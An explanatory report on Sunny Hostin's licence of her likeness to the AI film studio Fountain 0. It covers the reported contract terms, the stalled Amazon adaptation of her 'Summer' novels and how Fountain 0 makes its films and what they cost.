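# Sunny Hostin's licence of her likeness to the AI film studio Fountain 0

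## What did Sunny Hostin agree to?

In late August 2026, news came out that Sunny Hostin, an American lawyer and novelist who co-hosts the ABC daytime talk show "The View", had licensed her image and likeness to Fountain 0, a studio that generates its films with AI instead of shooting them with actors and cameras. Fountain 0 is to adapt her three "Summer" novels for the screen and may use her face in the adaptations. Much of the contract is not public. The available information comes from statements by Hostin and the studio, a few minutes of conversation on "The View", and press reports that disagree on some of the terms.

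A likeness is a person's recognisable appearance; some contracts and laws list name and voice separately. A likeness licence is a contract that lets someone else use a person's likeness for stated purposes while the person keeps the underlying right. Athletes and actors have long signed such licences for advertising and video games. AI video models, which generate clips from text, images or other clips, now also let a licensee make film scenes with a person who was never filmed for them.

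Mediaite's *View Co-Host Licenses Likeness to AI Company and Praises 'New Art Form'* cites two related deals involving other well-known people. The actor Michael Caine licensed his voice for an audiobook of "The Odyssey". The family of the actor Val Kilmer, who died in 2025, licensed his likeness for a significant part in the film "As Deep as the Grave".

### Hostin and Fountain 0

Hostin, whose birth name is Asunción Cummings Hostin, is a New Yorker with a Puerto Rican mother and an African American father, according to TV Insider's profile *Sunny Hostin*. Before moving into television, she attended Notre Dame Law School, clerked for an appellate court, and became a trial attorney and a federal prosecutor at the US Department of Justice, where she won an award for prosecuting sexual crimes against children. Disney Entertainment Television's biography *Sunny Hostin* also lists work as a host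 and legal analyst at CNN, six Emmy awards, a 2020 memoir and a production company, Sunny Hostin Productions. She has co-hosted "The View" since 2016. She is not a professional actor, though she had a cameo as herself in the 2017 comedy "Girls Trip". Her face would bring a film the recognition she has built on daytime television, and she relies on that recognition in her statement about the deal.

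Ash Koosha co-founded Fountain 0 and is its chief executive. The name refers to cost. In a May 2026 press release, Fountain 0 claimed that its techniques could cut the cost of a Hollywood film from $200 million or more to "close to zero". Its first feature, "Dreams of Violets", played at the Tribeca Film Festival in 2026.

### The announcement

The trade paper Variety broke the story. The earliest dated follow-up is The Blaze's *'The View' host licenses likeness to AI studio for hilariously liberal reason* (27 August 2026), so the announcement came that day or shortly before.

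Explaining the deal in her statement, Hostin said she found it "incredibly exciting" to see her novels filmed and to have her image "inserted in the productions", because audiences could then relate to her through the stories and not only as their author. She argued that good AI productions free writers and directors from budget limits and could open "a new art form" in which public personalities meet their audiences differently. She also said that Hollywood gives too little attention to diverse audiences, and she has since made this complaint at greater length.

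Koosha's reply, from a company release, was mostly praise. He called Hostin a "talent pioneer", the Los Angeles Times reported in *Sunny Hostin of 'The View' bets on AI clones*, and, according to Mediaite, conceded that this was "obviously new territory for major talent personalities". These are publicity statements, and the passages quoted in the press contain no contract terms. Their only concrete detail is that Hostin expects her image to be in the productions.

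Hostin was more cautious on air. She told her co-hosts on "The View" that she had "licensed my image" and that "I may appear." They mostly wanted to know how the deal would affect working actors. The show was on its summer break when the news came out, and the discussion took place in September. OK! Magazine, in *Sunny Hostin Accuses Hollywood of 'Insane' Racial Gatekeeping* (2026), dates the episode to Friday 11 September. The Western Journal's *Sunny Hostin Delivers Worst Racial Gripe in History* puts it on the following Monday, probably in error, since a second account also gives the Friday.

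The difference between "inserted" in August and "may appear" in September does not necessarily mean that anything changed. A licence ordinarily permits use without requiring it, so Fountain 0 could have the right to put Hostin in every film and still use her in none. The Blaze had already written in August that the adaptations "may use" her image.

Hostin also said that once a film exists, she can take it to a streaming service and ask whether the service will license and show it. This implies that no streamer had committed to the films when she spoke. OK! Magazine reported that she also called AI a "proof of concept" tool. A proof of concept usually serves to win money for a fuller production, whereas the plan she described was to offer a streamer the finished film. It is not clear from her remarks whether Fountain 0 has agreed to make finished films or proofs of concept.

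### The novels

Hostin calls the books beach reads, and their main characters are women of colour. She has said she wrote them because she liked the genre but could not find such characters in it. In an ABC Audio interview about the second novel, published by WMMO as *Sunny Hostin on how she's shaking up the beach-read genre*, she credited the novelist Toni Morrison's advice to write the book you want to read but cannot find.

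William Morrow published "Summer on the Bluffs" in May 2021, and it reached number 11 on the New York Times bestseller list. "Summer on Sag Harbor" followed on 2 May 2023 and "Summer on Highland Beach" in 2024. Each title refers to a place with a long history as a Black summer resort: Oak Bluffs on the Massachusetts island of Martha's Vineyard, Sag Harbor on Long Island, and Highland Beach in Maryland. The stories centre on friendship and family. In Zibby Media's interview *Sunny Hostin, SUMMER ON THE BLUFFS*, Hostin explained how her own infertility had inspired parts of the first book.

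### Rights in a book and rights in a face

A film of "Summer on the Bluffs" with Sunny Hostin in it needs two separate permissions, though she can, in principle, give both.

One permission covers the story. A novelist normally owns the book's copyright, which under US law includes the exclusive right to adapt it into a film or series. A producer can buy the film or television rights outright, but more often begins with an option, which is a paid, time-limited right to acquire them. TV Insider's *'The View': Sunny Hostin Teases 'Sacred' Part of New Book* reports that Hostin once told viewers of "The View" that Amazon had approved a pilot of her first novel and held "the option for all three books". An option of that kind covers plot, characters and titles, and would not have let Amazon put Hostin's face on screen.

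Permission to use Hostin's face rests on the right of publicity, the legal right to control commercial use of one's name, image or voice. In the United States, this right comes largely from state law. The law firm Cowan, Liebowitz & Latman notes in its *Trademark Law Alert* (2026) that no federal law yet protects a person's name, image or likeness as such. A licence of Hostin's face alone would allow Fountain 0 to cast her in somebody else's story, but not to film anything she has written.

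Fountain 0 needs both the story and the use of her face from Hostin. For its second feature, "Odysseus: The Fall", the studio didn't have to buy the story, because Homer's poem is out of copyright. It did need consent from the real people whose faces appear in the film, of whom there are thirteen according to SMARTmania's Czech-language review *AI „natočila“ celovečerní Odysseu*.

Hostin licensed her likeness rather than selling it. This matters because a seller gives up the right, while a licensor keeps it and can use it again once the licence ends, or sooner if the licence is not exclusive. Fondacaro (2026) wrote in *Sunny Hostin Claims Hollywood Is Racist Against Her*, a post on the conservative site NewsBusters, that she had "sold" it. The word in the other accounts is "licensed". Hostin used that word too, and as a former prosecutor she presumably knows the difference.

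In practice, a licence can differ little from a sale. Mundy (2026), writing in a law journal, gives the example of contestants on "America's Got Talent", who sign away their publicity rights in perpetuity, including for media not yet invented. A licence on those terms would leave the licensor with little more than a seller has. Nothing suggests that Hostin signed anything so broad, but the word "licensed" does not rule it out, and only the contract's duration and scope would show how much she gave up.

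### Digital replicas and synthetic performers

If Fountain 0 puts Hostin in a film, viewers will see a digital replica, a computer-made version of a real, identifiable person's face, body or voice. A replica can play someone other than the person it copies. Koosha's likeness plays Odysseus in "Odysseus: The Fall", and Hostin's could play one of her own characters. She has not said whether she expects to appear as a character or as herself.

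A synthetic performer is a generated character not meant to depict a real person. The best-known example is Tilly Norwood, an AI "actor" from the studio Particle6. Nobody can license Norwood's face the way Hostin licensed hers, because there is no real person to give consent or be paid.

The 2026 contract between the Hollywood studios and SAG-AFTRA, the US union of about 160,000 actors and other performers, has different rules for replicas of actors and fully generated characters. According to the Los Angeles Times, a studio that uses an actor's replica needs the actor's approval and must pay as if for an in-person performance. A producer who wants a fully generated character must notify the union in advance and show that the character brings "significant additional value" to the role.

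Hostin's films could contain both licensed and invented faces. Her licence covers only her own, and a trilogy about groups of friends and relatives needs many more. Fountain 0 has not said whether it will license those from other people, as it did for "Odysseus", or invent them.

### Terms reported, disputed and undisclosed

Everyone who has written about the deal agrees that it covers Hostin's image, but they differ on whether it covers her name. The Blaze wrote "name and likeness", and OK! Magazine wrote "name, books and likeness". The Los Angeles Times wrote "image and likeness", and Mediaite wrote only "likeness". This may be loose wording, since journalists shorten the stock American legal phrase "name, image and likeness" in different ways. But a name can be used commercially on its own, such as on a poster or above the title of a film in which the person's face never appears, and a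 careful contract would deal with it expressly.

It is less clear whether the licence covers Hostin's voice. The web address of the Los Angeles Times article includes the word "voice", but the article mentions only image and likeness when it describes her deal. The web address is weak evidence, because the word may come from an earlier headline or from the article's opening line, which is about celebrities in general cloning "their voice and likeness". The safest reading is that nobody has reported a voice licence. If there is none, Hostin's replica would have to stay silent or use another voice, unless the parties make a further agreement.

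OK! Magazine and Fondacaro both say that Hostin handed over the rights to her novels, while other accounts say only that Fountain 0 will adapt them. The studio cannot lawfully do so without the film rights, so presumably it has them or expects to get them. None of the coverage of the Fountain 0 deal explains what happened to Amazon's option. Hostin is probably free to deal with someone else if that option has lapsed, but she may not be if it is still running.

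Only The Blaze reports that Hostin "will maintain control of where it is used", referring to her image. That could mean that she can veto any scene, that she can approve each film, or only that the licence is limited to adaptations of her own books.

| Term | Reported | Disputed or undisclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Image | Part of the deal in all accounts | Whether she will appear, in which films and in what role |
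| Name | Part of the deal, according to The Blaze and OK! Magazine | Absent from the terms in the Los Angeles Times and Mediaite |
| Voice | No licence reported | Whether the contract covers it |
| Book rights | Fountain 0 is to adapt the "Summer" novels | Whether this contract transfers the film rights; what became of Amazon's option |
| Her control over use | She keeps control of where her image appears, according to The Blaze | What she can veto, and at what stage |
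| Fee | Nothing | Amount, and whether she shares in revenue |
| Length | Nothing | Start, end and any renewal |
| Exclusivity | Nothing | Whether she may license her likeness to other studios |
| Number of films | Adaptations of a three-book series | How many, and whether for film or television |
| Release date | None | Whether production has begun |

The Blaze gives one set of prices, $15 to $700 for people who let AI productions use their faces. These figures are no guide to Hostin's fee, because they appear in a passage about public sign-ups for background faces, whereas Hostin is a television host with a national audience and three novels to adapt.

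The number of films is uncertain. In her August statement, Hostin referred to "movie and TV form", so three books could become three features, a single series, or one feature made to test the market. Fountain 0 works quickly. It announced "Odysseus: The Fall" in July 2026 and released it on 16 September. But by early December, there appears to have been no script, trailer or release date for the Hostin adaptations, and neither side seems to have announced any change to the deal.

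## Why had her novels not been filmed already?

Hostin says Hollywood would not make them. According to OK! Magazine, she told her co-hosts on "The View" in September 2026 that she had tried for six years to get her stories made into films or series, and that "the gatekeeping in Hollywood around Black and Brown creative content is insane". When Joy Behar pressed her about the people AI might put out of work, she replied that "the studios just won't make these projects".

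Hostin is right that nobody has filmed her novels. She says this is because the people who decide what gets made hold back stories about Black and Brown characters, which is harder to check. The remarks quoted in the press leave out her announcement, on the same programme seven months earlier, that Amazon was going to make a series of "Summer on the Bluffs".

### How a book reaches the screen

A novel usually reaches the screen in stages, and it can stall at any of them. Usually a producer first buys an option, which prevents anyone else from buying the screen rights while it runs, often for a year or eighteen months with a right to renew. If the producer goes ahead, they pay the full purchase price, which the option contract normally fixes. Otherwise the option lapses, and the author keeps the option fee and can offer the rights to someone else.

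The producer uses the option period to develop the project. For a series, this means finding a showrunner, the head writer who also runs the production, and commissioning a script for the pilot, or first episode. A network or streaming service may then pay to shoot the pilot and judge the result, or it may order a whole season based on the scripts. Until it places an order, there is usually no cast or filming date. The industry calls this stage "development", and a book can spend years in it without anyone formally turning it down.

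Most optioned books are never filmed. Any exact percentage would be a guess, because studios announce the options they take far more readily than the ones they let go. But the rate is likely to be low for all authors, since an option costs very little compared with a season of television. A studio can therefore option many more books than it will ever film and then choose among the scripts. The main alternative to Hostin's explanation is that her novels stalled in development, as optioned books usually do.

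### The attempts to film "Summer on the Bluffs"

Hostin founded Sunny Hostin Productions in 2021, the year her first novel came out. About a year and a half later, in Blavity's *Sunny Hostin on the Real Power in Her Place on The View*, she said that Disney, which owns ABC, was backing the company and that she was working with the actor Octavia Spencer on a project based on one of her books. A biography that Disney Entertainment Television published in about 2023 describes the project as a drama series based on "Summer on the Bluffs", made with Spencer's company Orit Entertainment. The biography doesn't mention a streaming service or network.

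By December 2023 Amazon MGM Studios had bought the project and was producing the series with Hostin's and Spencer's companies, according to MEAWW's *'The View' co-host Sunny Hostin teams up with Octavia Spencer* (2023), which relays a report in Variety. Elizabeth Hunter, known for the films "Jumping the Broom" and "The Fighting Temptations", was to adapt the book and act as showrunner. The series was then in early development.

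Hostin sounded much more certain on 28 May 2024, the day her third novel went on sale. She said that Amazon had "just greenlit" the pilot and that Spencer would appear in the series if she had time, according to TV Insider. Greenlighting a pilot normally means agreeing to pay for filming it. There is no sign that anyone filmed this one, and the project still had no cast almost two years later. Amazon may have approved only a pilot script, or approved a pilot and then changed its mind.

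Both of Hostin's main partners then left. Disney Entertainment Television's biography of Hostin for the 2024–25 season of "The View" lists Spencer's company. The 2025–26 version omits it but still lists Amazon MGM Studios. Hunter's departure became public in February 2026, when Hostin announced a new showrunner, Norman Vance Jr., who had created the Disney Channel series "Saturdays" and worked on dramas including "Queen Sugar".

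Reports of that announcement differ in how certain they make the series sound. Hostin told her audience that the novel "will be a series on Amazon", and TheGrio's *Sunny Hostin’s novel ‘Summer on the Bluffs’ is becoming a show!* (2026) accepted her statement. Blex Media's *Sunny Hostin’s ‘Summer on the Bluffs’ Adaptation Taps Norman Vance Jr* noted that the project was still in development, with no casting or release date. It also listed 20th Television, a Disney studio, as an executive producer. After more than two years at Amazon, the series had a new head writer and the backing of another large company, but apparently no series order.

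The Fountain 0 deal came six months later. There is no published account of what happened in between. Amazon does not appear to have announced ordering or dropping the series, and neither Spencer nor Hunter seems to have said why she left. In November 2026, Hostin's biography on Disney Entertainment Television's website still listed the series as her company's first project, without naming a buyer. The same page had already left Amazon out in August 2025, well before Vance joined, so the omission is weak evidence that anything had changed.

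If Amazon took an option of ordinary length on the books in late 2023, it would have had to renew at least once to still hold it in February 2026. It could have let the option lapse at the next deadline, which would fit the timing of Hostin's new deal, but this is a guess.

Changes at Amazon are another possible explanation, since new executives often lose interest in projects that their predecessors bought. Vernon Sanders, who ran Amazon's television business while it was developing Hostin's series, left in 2025 (TheWrap, *Amazon TV Boss Vernon Sanders Exits After 7 Years*). Peter Friedlander, who has since become head of television, promoted a new head of drama and brought in new heads of comedy and young adult series (TheWrap, *Amazon MGM Studios Shakeup*). However, Vance was appointed after Sanders left, so the series survived at least that change, and nobody has publicly connected the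 reshuffle with Hostin.

### Does this history fit her account?

Her figure of six years is a little high, since it would mean she started in September 2020, eight months before her first novel was published. She could have been trying by then, because agents do send manuscripts to producers before publication, but the public record of her efforts begins with the company in 2021.

The books did attract studio interest. Amazon held an option on all three and kept working on the first through a change of showrunner, and Disney backed Hostin's company. Most novelists never get that far, and her job on a Disney-owned network probably helped.

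But a studio that options a novel may still not order the adaptation. Hostin's complaint makes more sense as one about orders than about options. On that reading, studios will pay a small sum for a story about Black women, announce it and hire people to write it, then decline to spend the large sum needed to film it. Her experience up to February 2026 is consistent with that, but also with Amazon disliking the scripts, doubting that enough people would watch, or having too many dramas in development.

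Cost is a weaker explanation. One Reddit user quoted by the Los Angeles Times guessed that "no film studio wants to give her the budget" for real actors. But "Summer on the Bluffs" is about three women and their godmother, a retired Wall Street trader who is about to give one of them her house on Martha's Vineyard. Other critics, summarised by OK! Magazine, pointed out that contemporary summer dramas don't need expensive effects and that an independent producer could film them traditionally. Hostin has not said whether she tried that.

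### What happened to similar books

A comparison with Elin Hilderbrand gives some idea of how unusual Hostin's wait has been. Hilderbrand, a white novelist, writes beach reads set on Nantucket, the next island along from Martha's Vineyard. Peacock scheduled an eight-episode series of her 2023 novel "The Five-Star Weekend", starring Jennifer Garner, for July 2026, about three years after the book's publication. Hostin's "Summer on the Bluffs" has been out for more than five years.

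However, Hilderbrand, one of the best-known writers in the genre, had published 29 books before any of them appeared as a television series. It is therefore not strange that Hostin's three novels had not been filmed. *Collegeville native Elin Hinderbrand's book is becoming a Peacock series* (Hunt, 2026) reports that "The Five-Star Weekend" was Hilderbrand's 29th novel and only the second to reach television. The first was "The Perfect Couple", on Netflix in 2024.

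Hilderbrand's adaptations have come faster since then. Seitz (2026), in *Elin Hilderbrand's TV Universe Expands With Adaptations for '28 Summers'*, reports that 20th Television, which had joined Hostin's series by early 2026, is developing two more of Hilderbrand's novels. The two executive producers of "The Five-Star Weekend" are attached to both, and the creator of "The Perfect Couple" is returning for one of them. One successful series evidently makes the next easier to sell, because the same people can go back to buyers with a result to show. A small bias in who gets the first chance could therefore grow into a large difference over a career, even if every later decision were purely commercial.

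An even closer comparison is at Amazon, where a newer novel by another white author overtook Hostin's. Lucy Score published the romance "Things We Never Got Over" in 2022, a year after Hostin's first novel, and Marie Claire's *Everything We Know About 'Things We Never Got Over'* lists showrunners and a large cast for the Prime Video series. But Score's showrunners said she had a "wildly passionate fanbase", and Amazon could have preferred her book for that reason alone.

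Amazon's planned series of "Fourth Wing", a fantasy bestseller by Rebecca Yarros, had the same setbacks as Hostin's. TheWrap's *Amazon’s ‘Fourth Wing’ Loses Showrunner Moira Walley-Beckett* reported in 2025 that the showrunner had left after about a year and that Amazon had neither ordered the series nor attached a cast. Yarros is white and her books are far better known than the "Summer" novels, so the loss of a showrunner and a long wait for an order are not by themselves signs of racial gatekeeping.

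Buyers have taken on some Black romances. Prime Video picked up "Seven Days in June", a love story by the Black novelist Tia Williams, with Felicia Pride as writer and showrunner, according to Black Film and TV's *Will Packer Media, Kinetic Content To Develop Tia Williams’ 'Seven Days In June'*. That was a development deal, though, and Hostin got stuck at that stage. A better example is "Love on the Vineyard", a finished film that Lifetime scheduled for 21 November 2026. Paula Patton plays an executive who goes back to Oak Bluffs, meets a former summer love and tries to save a historic inn. Tracey Edmonds, the producer of "Soul Food", is behind the film, according to Complex's *Janet Hubert Goes from Aunt Viv to Martha’s Vineyard*.

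Lifetime's film shows that, in the year Hostin turned to AI, a company was willing to pay human actors to perform a Black summer romance set in the same town as her first novel. But a single television film for a cable channel is a much smaller financial risk than a streaming drama based on a trilogy.

An earlier series may also have worked against her. Fox broadcast "Our Kind of People", a drama about wealthy Black families in Oak Bluffs that Vance helped write, for one season in 2021 and 2022. A cautious executive could take its cancellation as a reason not to try the setting again. That would be a commercial judgement, but it's fair to ask whether one failed series about white families on Nantucket would count against the next in the same way.

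### Why industry figures cannot settle one case

These comparisons involve a handful of books, chosen because they resemble Hostin's. Broader evidence comes from two long-running research projects that count who works on popular films and series, the Hollywood Diversity Report at the University of California, Los Angeles, and the Annenberg Inclusion Initiative at the University of Southern California. Over many years, both have found that people of colour hold a smaller share of leading, writing and directing jobs than their share of the US population. That supports the general part of Hostin's complaint, because a lasting gap across hundreds of productions is hard to attribute to a few bad scripts.

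Counts of released films do not show at which stage the gap arises, because they leave out every project that stalled before release, including "Summer on the Bluffs". They also record the race of actors, writers and directors, whereas Hostin's claim is about which novels get filmed. A direct test would take a large number of optioned novels, record each author's race and each book's main characters, sales and genre, and then check which ones got an order.

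Box-office data can help show whether studios have a good commercial reason for caution. The talent agency CAA compares the returns of films with more and less diverse casts in its Full Story Initiative. If films with diverse casts earn as much as others or more, studios could hardly defend turning them down on the ground that they lose money. Higher returns might even be a sign of bias, since a studio that accepts only the very strongest projects by Black writers will end up with a small number of unusually successful films. But averages can mislead because they cover only the films that got made. They don't show how the next project they would have accepted might have done, which is what matters for an author like Hostin.

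We could learn little about Hostin's own case even from perfect industry figures. In an invented example, one optioned novel in ten is filmed when its author faces no bias, and bias halves that chance to one in twenty. The chance that a novel is not filmed is then 90% without bias and 95% with it. Someone who thought it 50% likely that Hostin faced bias should raise that estimate only to about 51% on learning that her book had not been filmed. If half of optioned novels were filmed without bias and a quarter with it, the estimate should rise to 60%.

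The same arithmetic also means that her case can't show Hollywood is unbiased. Bias that halves an author's chances is a serious injustice, but it would be almost impossible to see in any single career, because most of the authors it harmed would have failed anyway. Hostin may be right about Hollywood but wrong about why Amazon has not made her series, or she may be right about both. The executives who handled the project know what, if anything, they objected to, but none of them appears to have discussed it publicly.

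## How does Fountain 0 make a film, and what does it cost?

Fountain 0 offers to make films for Hostin so cheaply that no studio has to approve a budget. By autumn 2026 it had released two features, "Dreams of Violets" and "Odysseus: The Fall", and its accounts of making them are the best guide to how it might film her novels. These accounts describe the process fairly well but are much vaguer about money, and nearly every figure comes from the company.

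### The people behind the studio

Ash Koosha and his brother Pooya founded Fountain 0. They were born in Iran and played in a band there. Ash said in Rotten Tomatoes' *Dreams of Violets Creators on How Their AI-Generated Film Was Made* that the authorities prosecuted them for giving a concert. The brothers then took part in *No One Knows About Persian Cats*, which Bahman Ghobadi directed in Tehran with a fake shooting permit. The film won an award at Cannes. The brothers left Iran in 2009. Ash has also worked in electronic music, according to SMARTmania.

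Their earlier company, Claigrid, has nothing to do with film. Fountain 0's *"Dreams of Violets" to World Premiere at Tribeca Festival* (2026), the press release for its first feature, describes Claigrid's aim as widening access to agentic AI (software that carries out multi-step tasks), especially for people who need extra income. LiFO's *Οδύσσεια*, a Greek news report, describes the company's business as personalising services through cloud AI. Neither description makes clear what Claigrid sells.

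The executive chairman, Tom Rogers, ran NBC's cable division, helped start the business channel CNBC and later headed TiVo, the maker of digital video recorders. He is also executive producer of both films. Of the three, only he has spent a career among buyers like the streaming services, to which Hostin may take a finished film.

### From script to finished film

Fountain 0 advertises its films as completely generated by AI, but Ash Koosha told Rotten Tomatoes that AI fully generated only the visuals of "Dreams of Violets" and that a good deal of work came before and after.

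Koosha wrote both films. "Dreams of Violets", a docudrama about the January 2026 protests in Tehran, began as a screenplay and drew on press reports and thousands of protesters' photographs and videos. For "Odysseus", he used working notes instead of a conventional script and left the text open to changes during post-production, according to Krajewski (2026), in *Odyseja ma kolejną konkurencję?*. Basir (2026), in *AI Odyssey film made for thousands drops*, reports that AI did not help with the writing, but LiFO lists Google's Gemini for research and Anthropic's Claude for language editing. Koosha may have written everything himself and used Claude only to edit his English.

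Next, Koosha plans the shots. On "Dreams of Violets" he decided where characters would stand and how they would move, and divided each sequence into shots, as he would have for a camera crew. Then he designed the people and places. He calls this preparation the most important and most artistic part of the process, because the director has to decide how people look at each other, where objects sit and how things move before asking a model for video.

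LiFO reports that Google's image generator Nano Banana produced still pictures for "Odysseus", while Fountain 0's own technology handled character placement, frame accuracy and the film's digital world. Working out a design in stills probably saves money. PetaPixel's *A Feature-Length AI-Generated ‘Live Action’ Movie Is Premiering at Tribeca* cites MIT Technology Review's calculation that generating five seconds of video takes as much energy as generating more than 700 high-quality images.

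Fountain 0 generates its video mainly with Kling, a model made by the Chinese company Kuaishou. The studio used it for every scene of "Odysseus" and also for "Dreams of Violets". Koosha told Rotten Tomatoes that at this stage the model "becomes the camera, becomes the world, and becomes the performance". SMARTmania says the best models can reliably generate only a few seconds of video at a time, or a few tens of seconds at most, and estimates that Koosha had to assemble "Odysseus" from thousands of fragments.

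A person watches each clip and either keeps it or rewrites the instructions and tries again. Most of the expense comes from these repeated attempts. Koosha said that people overestimate how closely a model follows instructions, and that composition and motion still need a lot of improvement.

Fountain 0's software then refines what Kling produces. Basir reports that it improves the resolution and keeps characters consistent from shot to shot. In Fountain 0's July press release, Pooya Koosha called the software the film's "secret sauce", but he also called Kling "absolutely critical" to the film's look. The studio hasn't explained how the software works or shown before-and-after footage. Anyone can pay to use Kling, so Fountain 0's advantage over other Kling users depends on the brothers' skill and on software that outsiders can't assess.

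The films' voices combine human and machine work. Much of the dialogue in "Dreams of Violets" is Ash Koosha's own voice, altered with common AI tools, according to TheWrap's review. Accounts of "Odysseus" disagree. The A.V. Club, citing The Hollywood Reporter, wrote that humans did the voices, while SMARTmania, summarising a review in The Verge, described AI dubbing that was hard to follow in places. Both could be right if people spoke the lines and software then altered their voices. The same method would let another performer voice a replica of Hostin.

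Music, editing, sound mixing and colour come last. Ash Koosha composed the score for "Odysseus", according to gen-ai.news' *The 2.5-hour AI-generated Odyssey movie is 2.5 hours too long* (2026). Pooya handles post-production, adjusting the colour and manipulating the footage to make it look more cinematic. Rogers called "Dreams of Violets" "truly a one man production", but in the next sentence credited Pooya with the finish and the cost control. That makes two people, which is still very few for a film.

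Fountain 0 does not follow the steps in a strict order. About thirty minutes into making "Dreams of Violets", Ash went back and changed the location and story in about fifteen minutes of scenes. On a conventional film, he would have had to bring back the cast and crew, and he said a star's agent would stop answering the phone.

### Two films and their budgets

The first film, *Dreams of Violets*, runs 75 minutes, according to Tribeca's programme page. Fountain 0 puts its cost at $2,000, or "less than $2,000" in the headline of the release. Rogers said that Ash made it at night over two months while working a day job.

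The figures for "Odysseus" are less settled. When Fountain 0 announced it, the film ran 135 minutes and had taken three months of part-time work. The company called the budget "extremely small" and said most of it went on cloud token credits, which are prepaid units for buying computing from AI services. According to SMARTmania, Koosha described the budget as "low to mid five-figure", while Fstoppers and Krajewski put it in the mid five figures.

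The released version ran about 150 minutes, a length gen-ai.news also gives, citing The Verge's review. Koosha therefore seems to have added 15 minutes after the announcement. It is unclear whether the three months and the budget include that work.

In the table, "low to mid five-figure" is taken to mean $20,000 to $50,000. The table also includes "Hell Grind", an AI-generated fantasy film by the American startup Higgsfield, which has published more production figures than Fountain 0.

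| | Dreams of Violets | Odysseus: The Fall | Hell Grind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 75 minutes | About 150 minutes | 95 minutes |
| Reported budget | $2,000 | $20,000–$50,000 | Under $500,000 |
| Reported working time | Two months, at night | Three months, part-time | 14 days of generation |
| Main makers | Two | Two | 15 |
| Budget per finished minute | $27 | $133–$333 | Up to about $5,300 |

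"Odysseus", the studio's second film, is twice as long as "Dreams of Violets" but cost ten to twenty-five times as much, so each finished minute was at least five times as expensive. Koosha may have rejected more clips, used a more expensive setting or paid for things he got free the first time. Both budgets are tiny next to the $250 million reported for Christopher Nolan's "The Odyssey".

### Why rejected clips decide the cost

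A simple formula gives the cost of generating a film's footage:

C = T × r × c

C is the cost in dollars, T is the length of the finished film in seconds, r is the number of seconds generated for each second kept, and c is the price of one generated second. If the director used every clip whole, r would be 1. r rises whenever the director rejects a clip or the editor trims one.

For "Dreams of Violets", T is 4,500 seconds. The price per second depends on the model version, picture quality and payment plan, none of which Fountain 0 has disclosed. Higgsfield, whose platform hosts models from several developers, was offering both Kling 3.0 and Kling 4.0 in August 2026. At an assumed ten cents a second, generating 75 minutes once costs $450, so $2,000 would allow an r of about 4.4, meaning Koosha could have discarded a little over three seconds for each one he kept.

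The makers of "Hell Grind" discarded far more footage. The Philippine Herald's *Trailer Launched For History-Making AI Feature Film, Hell Grind*, which reprints the company's announcement, reports that the team generated 16,181 clips to produce the 253 finished shots in the first 25 minutes, or about 64 clips per shot. *The AI Movie 'Hell Grind' Made Me Feel Something Real* (2026), by a reporter who saw the film and spoke to Higgsfield's chief executive, Alex Mashrabov, reports that the team generated around 100 hours of material for the whole film. Since the film runs 95 minutes, r is about 63.

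Sixty-four is a ratio of clips and r is a ratio of seconds, so the two numbers don't confirm each other, though they seem to. Creative Bloq's *The future is one person making a whole film*, an interview with Mikhail Kumarov, who worked on the film, puts each generated clip at about 15 seconds. The finished shots in the first 25 minutes average about six seconds. The editors therefore cut more than half the footage from the clips they used, and r for that part of the film is roughly 160.

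That would mean 67 hours of footage for the first 25 minutes and only 33 hours for the other 70. The team may have become much more efficient, or somebody may have calculated "around 100 hours" by multiplying 95 minutes by 64, which gives 101 hours. An r of 63 is better treated as a low estimate for "Hell Grind" than as a measurement.

At ten cents a second, "Dreams of Violets" would have cost about $28,000 to generate with an r of 63, and $72,000 with an r of 160. Ten cents may be too low. KOCPC's *Behind the Scenes of Hell Grind, the First AI Feature Film* (2026) gives a cost of $69,000 for the first 25 minutes, or about 28 cents per generated second if every clip lasted 15 seconds. But KOCPC is a weak source, and the $69,000 may cover still images and other computing as well as video. "Hell Grind" also used a different model, Seedance 2.0.

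| Assumed price per generated second | r that $2,000 allows for Dreams of Violets | r that $20,000–$50,000 allows for Odysseus | Cost of 75 minutes at an r of 63 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.05 | 8.9 | 44–111 | $14,000 |
| $0.10 | 4.4 | 22–56 | $28,000 |
| $0.28 | 1.6 | 8–20 | $79,000 |

The budget for "Odysseus" is easy to believe. At ten cents a second, Koosha could have rejected most of what he generated on that budget, and at the top of the range he could have been nearly as selective as the "Hell Grind" team.

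Explaining the $2,000 cost of "Dreams of Violets" requires more favourable assumptions. If Koosha had already generated the fifteen minutes that he changed, he paid for about 90 minutes of scenes. At ten cents a second, the footage he could afford to generate for each minute of scenes then falls to 3.7 minutes. Perhaps he planned in enough detail that most clips were usable. It may also have helped that a fragmentary docudrama can include rough images that would ruin a polished one. He may have accepted clips that a stricter director would have rejected, and TheWrap complained of stiff movement and generic expressions. Or he may have paid less than the usual price, through free credits or a flat-rate plan.

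Higgsfield's guide for its customers helps explain why r is so hard to keep low. People often add one detail to a prompt at a time and pay for a new clip each time. They describe the camera and lighting in words, then regenerate until the clip matches what they meant, and they generate repeatedly in search of a matching face. Higgsfield sells tools that are supposed to fix these problems, so it has a reason to stress them, but it also knows first-hand how customers spend their credits. The company refunded customers when a technical fault stopped Kling from producing clips, but customers normally bear the cost of a clip that arrives intact and looks wrong.

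### What the $2,000 leaves out

The largest omission from the reported budget is the brothers' time. If Ash worked four hours a night for sixty nights, his time at $25 an hour would come to $6,000, three times the reported budget, without counting Pooya's post-production. Rogers compared the film with an independent production costing $2 million or more, but a large part of such a budget normally goes on paying people, and the brothers apparently worked for nothing.

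The figure also seems to leave out the studio's software. The brothers developed it themselves and can spread the expense over many films, so charging all of it to the first would be unfair. But somebody still has to pay for it, and a rival without it would have to build similar software or rely on what the model makers provide. Legal work, publicity and Rogers's time would also normally count as company overheads.

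"Hell Grind" gives a rough idea of a budget that includes some of these things. The Philippine Herald reports that $400,000 of the total of just under $500,000 went on computing. That left less than $100,000 for everything else, including a team of 15 directors, camera specialists and editors. If the team had received all of it, each person would have got under $7,000. That could be reasonable pay for two weeks, but the 14 days cover only generating the footage, and Higgsfield has not said how long the writing, preparation and editing took. The chief executive told the reporter that people wrote the script except for a few short filler moments, which he thought worked less well. The prompts typically ran to about 3,000 words.

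Fountain 0 may also be buying video for less than it costs to produce. According to SMARTmania, OpenAI was reportedly losing about a million dollars a day on its video model Sora 2 and scheduled the model's shutdown for 24 September 2026. Kuaishou may run Kling at a profit, but a studio whose plans depend on another company's model is vulnerable to price increases.

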